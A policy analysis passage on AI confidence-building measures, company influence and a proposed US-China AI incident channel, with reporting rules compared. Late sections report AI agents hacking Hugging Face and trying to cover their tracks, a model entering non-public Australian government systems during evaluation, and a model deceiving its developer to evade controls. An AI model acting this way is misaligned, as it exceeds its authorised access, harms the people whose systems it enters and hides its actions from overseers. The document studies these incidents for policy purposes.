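The doubtful item from 2023 is watermarking, which would restrain a government only if it promised to mark everything it made with AI. The CNAS list has two doubtful items. The first is a general code of conduct, and Horowitz and Scharre thought states might prefer an informal code that did not restrain their capabilities. The second is their incidents agreement, with rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces. It would restrain behaviour if it copied the 1972 naval agreement's rules on dangerous manoeuvres, but it could instead consist of notices and consultations. Puscas's doubtful item is stronger domestic controls against proliferation, which would not limit the state that adopted them but might well limit its companies.

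A simple count supports the prediction. The CNAS and UN lists contain five clear limits among 23 measures, and the 2023 list has none among six. But the 2023 list is so short that the difference could be chance. If every measure had a five-in-23 probability of being a limit, a list of six would contain none nearly a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that all five limits restrict how armed forces use AI. An AI company could accept every one of them without changing its next training run, so the lists provide little evidence about whether company authors resist limits that would hurt their employers.

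Among the documents mainly about frontier models, two by outsiders propose no limits, like the company list, and Plan A proposes one. Plan A is in the table because it proposes a limit, so it shows that such proposals exist but not how common they are.

A list can evidently be modest even without company authors. This weakens the case that company authorship explains why limits were missing in 2023, but doesn't disprove it, because company authors could still have blocked a measure that the others wanted. Company leaders also later proposed limits, which further complicates the explanation.

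### Did the authors choose what seemed feasible?

Perhaps all kinds of authors leave out limits because they expect governments to reject them. Two small surveys offer relevant evidence, but their results differ somewhat.

At the end of May 2024, Puscas put her ten suggested measures, with 16 ways of carrying them out, to a workshop of delegates from all the UN's regional groups. Delegates scored each of the 16 from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Agreeing limits on high-risk uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but scored 3.2 for acceptability, behind ten others. National AI strategies scored up to 3.7 for acceptability and at most 3.3 for impact. Puscas suggests that the limits lost some support because they would result in a politically binding document.

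So delegates found the most useful measure harder to accept, as the feasibility explanation predicts. But a score of 3 meant "moderate" acceptability, and the limits scored above that. They also scored higher than a new international mechanism for discussing AI safety, which got 2.8 even though it would have restricted no one, so the delegates seem to have been warier of new institutions than of limits.

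These scores are evidence against omitting limits on the grounds that states would refuse to consider them. They count only slightly against the 2023 paper, whose claim was about states limiting the development of their own capabilities. Most countries neither train frontier models nor possess nuclear weapons, so their delegates could approve of restraint in high-risk uses without giving up much. Puscas treats the scores as illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

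Kimmel polled 13 people about dialogue between the US and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six came from track-two dialogues and AI safety work. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress and then for importance in reducing serious risks.

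Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials, however, gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and close holes in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four areas led:

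- the danger that present or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with cheap exchanges of information on the weapons threats and working up to closer cooperation.

If experienced negotiators doubt that even a conversation would get far on ten of 12 topics, they would presumably give a training pause even less chance. Kimmel's history of earlier talks supports their caution. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. This constraining measure depended on judging the other side's intent, and Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable. Milder measures, such as agreements to talk, also broke down when relations worsened. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited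 Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change.

The survey had only 13 respondents, who came from Kimmel's professional contacts and their referrals, and everyone in the diplomatic group was American. People who spent years in frustrating talks may also be too pessimistic about the next round. Still, the survey offers a reason for modest proposals that does not depend on anyone's commercial interests, and it comes from people who had taken part in talks with Chinese officials.

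Feasibility and company influence partly overlap as explanations, though. A government deciding whether it can offer a rival some restraint in AI will consider how hard its own companies would fight the offer. An outside expert who then drops the idea as unrealistic may be deferring to those companies, even with no contact with them.

### Company money behind independent lists

A list without company authors may still come from an organization that companies help fund. A grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation, funded the CNAS report. But CNAS itself received contributions from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2021). The magazine accused the think tank of advancing its donors' interests in the name of national security. CNAS offers its corporate partners access to its network of experts and a chance to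 help shape policy conversations, but says it keeps sole editorial control of its publications.

The other documents have similar links to companies. Microsoft funded the UNIDIR programme in 2022, alongside five governments, and in 2024, alongside nine. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) puts Amazon's contribution for the year to June 2025 at $500,000 to $999,999. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* page lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Facebook among the supporters of the programme in which Singer works.

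The same is true of the 2023 authors from CNAS and from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google's charitable arm among donors of $1 million or more, and Microsoft and Nvidia among smaller ones. It also lists a safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023, so that gift must have come after the workshop. CSET's largest donor by far is the foundation Open Philanthropy.

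None of this shows that a donor changed any list. In this small sample, company funding is not associated with fewer limits. The UNIDIR programme received money from Microsoft and published two clear limits, one of which delegates rated the most effective option. But the overlap means that sorting documents by their authors' employers does not produce a comparison group free of company involvement. A Microsoft employee co-wrote the 2023 list, and Microsoft was also helping to fund the UN programme that produced the 2024 list.

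## Are the measures on the list cheap and self-serving?

Independent experts also left limits on AI development out of their lists, so the gap in the 2023 proceedings is weak evidence that companies shaped them to suit themselves. A critic can still object to the measures that the proceedings did include. The objection has four premises:

1. Companies helped to choose the measures.
2. The measures cost the companies little, or match what they already did.
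3. Measures of this kind reveal little about a company's intentions.
4. They may displace limits that would do more.

The first is true, as the author list shows. The other three need more evidence.

### Who makes these claims?

Most of the people who make these criticisms were writing about something other than the 2023 list. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues studied regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the industry they govern. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, as a way for the industry to exert influence. Hosting a workshop is an obvious way to set an agenda. But the interviews recorded opinions, and they concerned regulation inside the United States, not measures between states.

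Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise the worry about displacement in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study of promises that companies made to the Biden White House. They warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when the company changes nothing.

The think tank CNAS (2025) expects companies' existing voluntary promises to share information with the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more costly. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because a measure that is becoming more costly may not stay cheap.

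Most criticism of the list itself comes from Shoker and colleagues, who wrote it and acknowledged the weaknesses of system cards and watermarks. They also noted that some of their suggestions were already being developed as consumer protections, so much of the remaining work was persuading governments and companies to adopt them for international security. Sympathetic readers will see this as a head start, while critics will say the companies recommended what they already planned to do.

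Four of the six measures clearly overlap with work that companies had already done, begun or promised. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 and released evaluation software for anyone to use. An industry coalition was writing provenance standards, and several companies had agreed in May to the public test at DEF CON. In July, shortly before the proceedings came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised the White House that they would red-team their models, share information about risks, report on capabilities and safety, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Only the hotline and the incident-sharing scheme would have required something substantially new, and governments would run the hotline.

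### What makes a signal believable?

The third premise rests on a theory of how rivals judge each other's intentions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is so damaging that some peaceful bargain would usually leave both sides better off. Part of his answer was that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reasons to misrepresent them. A government planning an attack will claim to be peaceful, just as a peaceful government would, so its rival learns little from the claim.

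In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to be believed. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters or allies will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more: costs the sender pays in instalments and costs the sender can partly recover later.

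CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies all four kinds of costly signal to AI. A developer could tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or sink money into test facilities. It could accept continued verification, for instance of how it uses the chips in its data centres, which would be an instalment cost. Investing in interpretable models would be a recoverable cost, because the developer might offset it over time.

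An invented example shows when such a signal works. Suppose that one AI company is cautious and another is reckless, and that a foreign government can't tell which is which. Either company would gain 10 units if the government took it for the cautious one, perhaps through contracts or lighter restrictions. A signal separates the two only if

cost to the cautious company < benefit < cost to the reckless company.

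Suppose a company gains 10, before costs, from adopting either of two measures. Publishing a system card costs any company 1, so a cautious company and a reckless one both publish, each comes out 9 ahead, and the government can't tell which company is cautious. A limit on development costs the cautious company 6, because it would have paused for safety tests on some models anyway. It costs the reckless company 15, because it had planned to race ahead. The cautious company accepts the limit and still gains 4. The reckless company would lose 5, so it refuses, and the government can now tell them apart.

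The result depends on how much a cautious reputation is worth. At 5, neither company would accept the limit. At 20, both would, and the government would again be unable to tell them apart. The government would still benefit because both companies would be working under a limit, whereas it gains nothing comparable when both publish system cards.

Even the cautious company loses 6 in this example, just as a well-meaning sender loses something by the usual ways of reassuring a rival, such as giving up a capability. Outside checks can reduce that loss. Suppose that independent testers examine the system cards, and that a company caught in a false one loses 30, including the benefit it had hoped for. The cautious company writes a true card and loses only 1. A true card would expose the reckless company, so it has to lie. If its chance of being caught is *p*, it loses 1 + 30*p* on average by lying,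 which is more than the benefit of 10 when *p* is above 0.3.

A government learns little from a system card that nobody can check, because a reckless company can lie in it without being caught. This, rather than the low cost of producing the card, makes it a poor signal. Critics who call the measures cheap would do better to ask which ones outsiders could verify.

The example also assumes that a limit hurts a reckless company more than a cautious one, which may be wrong. The cost could depend mostly on market position. A careless company that had fallen behind might welcome a limit that held back the leader, so a company's support for a limit can be self-serving too. Even a short delay is expensive for a leader. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who argued in June 2026 that labs have only a few months after a release to earn good margins, and that every week of delay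 uses up some of that time.

### "Decoding Intentions" and OpenAI's board

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used the theory to compare two companies' decisions. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, while Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude. They counted both as costly signals, the card as a sign of concern for safety and the delay as a sign of restraint. But they thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months before GPT-4 had overshadowed the card. The invented example treats a system card as nearly costless, which is a harsher view of system cards than theirs.

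*Decoding Intentions* also gives reasons for caution about all signals from companies. A company's interests may diverge from those of the state where it has its headquarters, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Anthropic might regard a delayed release as a real sacrifice, while a foreign ministry might take it for a marketing decision. Even if the ministry read the delay correctly, it would learn only about Anthropic, not about how the Pentagon intended to use AI. The paper suggests that signals could be more powerful when governments and companies coordinate their words and actions.

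Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out. According to Futurism, which drew on an email seen by the *New York Times*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her over it and said it put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

The board dismissed Altman that November. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that matters had come to a head after the paper, but that the four directors who voted to dismiss him did so because they had concluded they could not believe what he told them. She also thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. Altman soon returned, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to CBS News's coverage of their testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's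 case against OpenAI. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, disputed the former directors' account. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that they cited a law firm's review, which rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

This suggests that Altman thought a public comparison of the two companies' safety signals could do real damage. He would have had less reason to object if he had believed that regulators and other outsiders ignored such signals. It does not show whether the brief was right about the companies.

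### How do the six measures score?

The table applies the test to the measures as the 2023 paper describes them. Its entries are judgements about the measures' designs, because companies and governments had not yet tried most of the measures between rival states.

| Measure | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Development it limits | Does it cost a reckless company more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
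| Crisis hotlines | None, because governments run them | Whether the other side answers | None | No |
| Incident sharing | Medium: embarrassment, legal risk, clues for competitors | Little, unless a victim or another company notices the incident | None | Only if hidden incidents come out |
| System cards | Low to medium: tests, staff time, admissions that critics can use | The public version of a model, but often not the base model | None | Only if someone can test the claims |
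| Provenance and watermarks | Low to medium: engineering, perhaps some lost customers | Whether a particular file carries a mark | None, though a promise to mark everything would limit covert use | No |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Medium for red teaming: access, staff, unwelcome findings; low for table-top exercises | How the model behaves, as far as access allows | None | Yes for red teaming, if testers have enough access |
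| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Low: expert time, little loss of competitive secrets | The questions, and the answers of any model they can use | None | Only if the results become public |

Joint red teaming best withstands the charge that these measures are easy and self-serving. Testers can see for themselves how a model behaves, so a company with something to hide would have more to lose. But this holds only if the testers have access to more than the public version of the model.

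Incident sharing could even mislead governments, because a careful company that searches its records will find more incidents to report than a careless one that does not look. Anthropic found several of its 2026 incidents by searching its records. In terms of the example, honest reporting might cost the cautious company 4 and the reckless one 1. A government that judged companies by the number of incidents they reported would trust the wrong one, so it would also need to know how hard each company had looked.

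The third premise therefore holds for most of the list as written. It is weakest for red teaming and, to a lesser extent, system cards, which could become informative signals if outsiders had enough access to check them.

### Has disclosure been cheap in practice?

Two studies measure what companies disclosed after the 2023 list came out. They share two authors and use similar methods, so they are not fully independent.

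Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two people scored every item separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

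The results fit the charge that companies disclose what suits them. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Even OpenAI did not get the points for reporting its main model's limitations and appropriate uses, although a system card is supposed to cover both. The companies' lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

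A company that missed a point may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others in private, and it has good reason to be discreet about security. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether the promise made a difference.

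The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the data used in training to the way people use the finished model. Seven companies filed their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

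Changes in the index explain some of that fall, though it is unclear how much. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

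Better evidence comes from cases where a company stopped disclosing information it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. The card for o3, a later model, contained much less about enforcement. Companies also became less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to do so, down from 74% a year earlier.

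Companies have cut back on disclosure, which suggests that it has drawbacks for them. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues think that reporting risks could also expose a company to lawsuits. This may help explain why 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

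IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which want assurance about the models they build on, and it reported a total cost of about $10 million for one model. Frontier developers have secrets that cost more to develop. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, their disclosures are a poor guide to which of them is more careful.

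OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about risks and safeguards than about the resources used to build their models. Each satisfied three of the index's five indicators on risks and four of the five on safeguards, but neither satisfied more than three of the 34 on resources such as data and computing power. This split is close to the division between safety and performance research behind the 2023 list.

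A weaker version of the second premise therefore holds. The safety disclosures on the list burden companies, but apparently less than releasing the information they withheld would. For example, only IBM and Writer, a smaller American developer, disclosed the computing power used in the final training run, a figure a government would need to verify a limit on training. Both studies predate the incident disclosures and embedded evaluators of 2026, so they may understate what companies now reveal.

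### Do modest measures lead to limits or replace them?

A measure can serve a company's interests and still be useful. Governments also join agreements because they expect to benefit. Not every CBM needs to prove good intentions. If two governments both want to avoid a war over a malfunction, a message that is easy to send can help them do it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner observe that the United States benefited from its Cold War hotline with Moscow. Such messages are weak evidence of intentions, which matters more when a government wants to know what a rival's developers are planning.

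A measure that requires little new work from the companies that proposed it may still require real changes from others. Alibaba satisfied none of the transparency index's five risk indicators, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, satisfied one. Both would have to do more new work than OpenAI to produce a good system card. Such a measure could raise standards across the industry, although officials in Beijing might object that American companies were turning their own practices into an international norm.

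Another reply is that companies cannot bind states. This is a fair reason for OpenAI's staff not to have offered restraint by the American armed forces, though Horowitz and Scharre had no power over governments either and still proposed three military limits. But it does not explain why the list contains no limits that companies could have accepted on their own.

The 2023 paper also expresses the hope that small measures will grow into formal rules. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes a similar case for "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises certain safeguards if its models reach a given level of danger. Companies can try these out voluntarily, and regulators may later enforce them. When the Carnegie paper appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed versions.

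Something like this has since happened with risk thresholds, the points at which companies would add safeguards or withhold a model. Wan and colleagues report that by late 2025 policymakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere had required companies to draft and publish these thresholds. A voluntary practice became a legal duty within a few years, but because the duty they describe is to write and disclose the thresholds, companies still have much of the choice about where to set them.

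European states agreed at Helsinki to give notice of large military exercises, and eleven years later, at Stockholm, they agreed to limits on holding them. AI developers can release several generations of models in eleven years. Even if small measures lead to limits, the limits may come too late for the models that first worried people.

The fourth premise is a reasonable suspicion, but no documented case supports it. To establish it, a critic would need a case in which officials gave up a limit because companies had offered disclosure instead. Wang and colleagues explain how a promise might create false comfort, but they score companies and do not trace what governments decided. MacCarthy and Schonander advise putting disclosure ahead of negotiation, but their advice does not show that either government had been ready to accept a limit.

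## What part do companies play in hotlines and incident channels?

Shoker and colleagues treat both hotlines and incident sharing as forms of communication. Rival governments use a hotline to explain themselves during a crisis, while companies can share incidents at any time to stop accidents from happening again. Near misses are therefore worth reporting too. Shoker and colleagues note that incident sharing is common practice in aviation, healthcare and the electric vehicle industry.

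They also mention the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose new touchscreen controls confused its crew in 2017 and contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors. A hotline would not have prevented the collision, but any navy about to install similar screens would have wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Hotlines fail when one side won't answer, as happened in the balloon crisis of February 2023. Labs can start sharing information about incidents through informal contact, before there is an international body for it.

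The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 links governments, like a hotline, but most of the information it is meant to carry will start inside companies.

### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

After meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). By 26 September, just after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an agreement.

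The U.S. and Chinese statements on the channel are very short. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese State Council used nearly the same words but kept the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a summary by the official news agency Xinhua, mentions the channel in one sentence. None of these passages names a company or gives companies a task.

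China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. This arrangement is closer to a traditional hotline, and companies have no obvious role in it.

Bessent later said that the AI channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Most of the leading American models belong to private companies, so Washington has in effect offered to speak for OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. But as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

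Without a shared threshold, each government presumably decides for itself whether an incident at one of its companies is serious enough to report. Before that, the company decides whether to tell officials about the incident. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Lim and Kok point out that the proposal did not involve the private sector.

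The two governments were supposed to discuss such questions in November. China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue, and both governments promised another exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent linked the next round to Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet, and said it would include sharing methods for testing models. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for that round.

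Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Neither point is evidence that the promised exchange took place, so the exchange and any attendance by company staff remain unconfirmed.

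### How would a notification travel?

Suppose an American developer is testing a group of AI agents, and they break into a Chinese company's servers. For Beijing to hear about it through the channel, the developer first has to notice the break-in, judge it serious and tell an official. The US government then has to assess the report and send a message.

A company has to detect an incident before it can report it, and reporting rules do little to speed up detection. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to what it calls critical safety incidents. But the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a deadline of this kind would not have started until then.

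Someone inside the company must then make a judgement, and the Vincennes case shows how this can go wrong. The commander of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, correctly concluded that the approaching aircraft was civilian. According to Shoker and colleagues, he did not share his assessment because he believed the Vincennes' Aegis technology was superior to his own judgement. An engineer who suspects that a test has reached a real network, while the monitoring software shows it as contained, is in a similar position. SB 53 helps somewhat by protecting employees who work on such risks from retaliation and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

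A company that does recognise an incident may have to report it. The main rules are as follows.

| Rule | What calls for a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
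| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nothing compulsory; members share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members | None |

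SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained more efficiently with fewer.

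The break-in at the Chinese company would therefore probably not qualify unless somebody was hurt or the agents had deceived their developer. If it did qualify, the report would go to the emergency office in Sacramento, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. The immediate reporting that the White House's AI task force demanded in October would inform the federal government more directly.

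The European rules are broader. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds the deadlines in the table. If the EU rules cover the model, the break-in might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the AI Office in Brussels could learn of it within five days, possibly before anyone in Washington did. So American companies have already accepted a duty to report directly to a friendly foreign authority.

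Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 that involves no government. It is close to the informal sharing between labs that participants in the 2023 workshop imagined, but no Chinese company signed it. A warning shared under the agreement would reach the developer's American competitors but not the company whose servers the agents had entered.

Once US officials have the report, they must work out whether it is accurate and whether anyone ordered the break-in. They may want to check it against secret intelligence, which takes time and can make them reluctant to tell Beijing how they know something. No published rule sets a deadline for this assessment or names the agency responsible. The two officials who opened the talks, Bessent and He, handle economic policy, and it is unclear whether their staff would also be on call for a cyber emergency.

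Even a message sent promptly can go unanswered or be misread. Besides the unanswered call of 2023, Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert. Without one, the recipient might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

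Chinese law makes the timing worse. Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or sooner if critical infrastructure is involved. The Chinese victim in the example would therefore have to tell its government on the day it noticed the break-in. Even if SB 53 applied, the American developer would have up to 15 days to tell California. Beijing could know for two weeks that American software was attacking a Chinese company while Washington knew nothing. If Beijing asked about the attack, Washington would truthfully deny knowing of it, but the denial would be unconvincing.

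### The attack on Hugging Face

Something similar happened in July 2026, though the victim was not Chinese. An autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company whose staff had helped with the 2023 list. According to a Straits Times headline on the later investigations, the agents also tried to cover their tracks.

Hugging Face knew about the attack while it was still going on. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

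A company under attack may not know who is attacking it. Hugging Face could describe what was happening to its own systems, but OpenAI held the records that would show whether the agents were its own and what instructions they had received. A government that wanted to reassure another needed both kinds of information. Washington could not have sent a useful warning until someone had traced the agents to OpenAI and told an official, because before then it could only have reported an attack by an unknown party.

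SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to make such a report. Nothing suggests that anyone died or was injured, so the requirement would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, rather than Hugging Face, and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, if the rules covered the model. But the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on such models until August. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement did not entitle Hugging Face to a warning either, because Hugging Face had not signed it.

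The channel with China did not exist when the attack happened in July. Bessent disclosed the American proposal for it on 20 September, and the two governments announced their agreement on 26 September. Delangue, the chief executive of the company that was attacked, spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. China has a permanent seat there, so its diplomats heard from him, at least seven weeks after the attack, before the US government had a dedicated channel to them.

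If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated programs breaking into a Chinese company two months before a summit. It would have wanted to know quickly whether the US government was behind the attack and whether it was over. Only OpenAI could have supplied the evidence to answer these questions, and in July no published rule clearly required it to give that evidence to Washington immediately.

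A less dramatic incident involved a foreign government. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a hostile act. The same intrusion into a Chinese ministry's health data would have been much harder to explain, particularly if the ministry found it first.

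### Should companies have a line of their own?

Several people have proposed bringing companies closer to the exchange. On 23 September, at the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system, Amodei's last step, and left out verification.

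Speed is the main argument for giving companies a direct line. After an attack by AI agents, the developer's engineers can answer questions that a ministry could only pass on, and they can also shut the agents down. They could tell the victim which addresses the agents were using and which weaknesses the agents had found. These details are most useful within hours, when officials may still be deciding which department should handle the matter.

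Companies will worry that a full incident report would give away their secrets, but an initial warning need not include any. In the invented case of the Chinese company, Beijing would first need to know that

- the agents belonged to a named American developer
- no government agency had ordered the attack, as far as Washington knew
- the developer had stopped the agents, or had not yet managed to
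- an engineer was available to help the victim

The developer would lose very little by confirming this except its reputation for keeping its agents under control. The technical account could follow later, with sensitive parts removed. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

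Legal liability is harder to deal with, because even a short warning can be an admission. A company that tells a victim "these were our agents" has handed over evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers will want to investigate before anyone picks up the phone. Lawmakers can reduce this fear. A US law of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits over sharing data about cyberattacks, and SB 53 keeps incident reports out of reach of California's public records law. Neither would stop a Chinese victim from suing in a Chinese court. (Competition law can also discourage rivals from sharing information.)

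Chinese and American law can also complicate direct contact with Chinese developers. China's 2021 rules require companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. An American lab that warned a Chinese lab about a flaw in its software should therefore assume that the Chinese government would soon know. The rules also restrict what Chinese companies and researchers may tell foreigners about flaws that are not yet public. In 2019 FIRST, the international association of computer emergency response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export controls. A body modelled on those teams, as the 2023 workshop imagined, could face the same problem, since it would have to include Chinese developers to be of much use between the two countries.

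Relations between American and Chinese AI companies are poor. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent disclosed the proposed channel, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. An American developer would probably be reluctant to call those companies about its own failures.

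A government may also have secret intelligence that a company lacks, showing, for example, that an apparent accident was sabotage, or that someone had stolen the model and was running it elsewhere. The company could then sincerely tell a foreign government that its agents had malfunctioned, and be wrong. If Washington gave a different explanation, Beijing would have reason to doubt both accounts.

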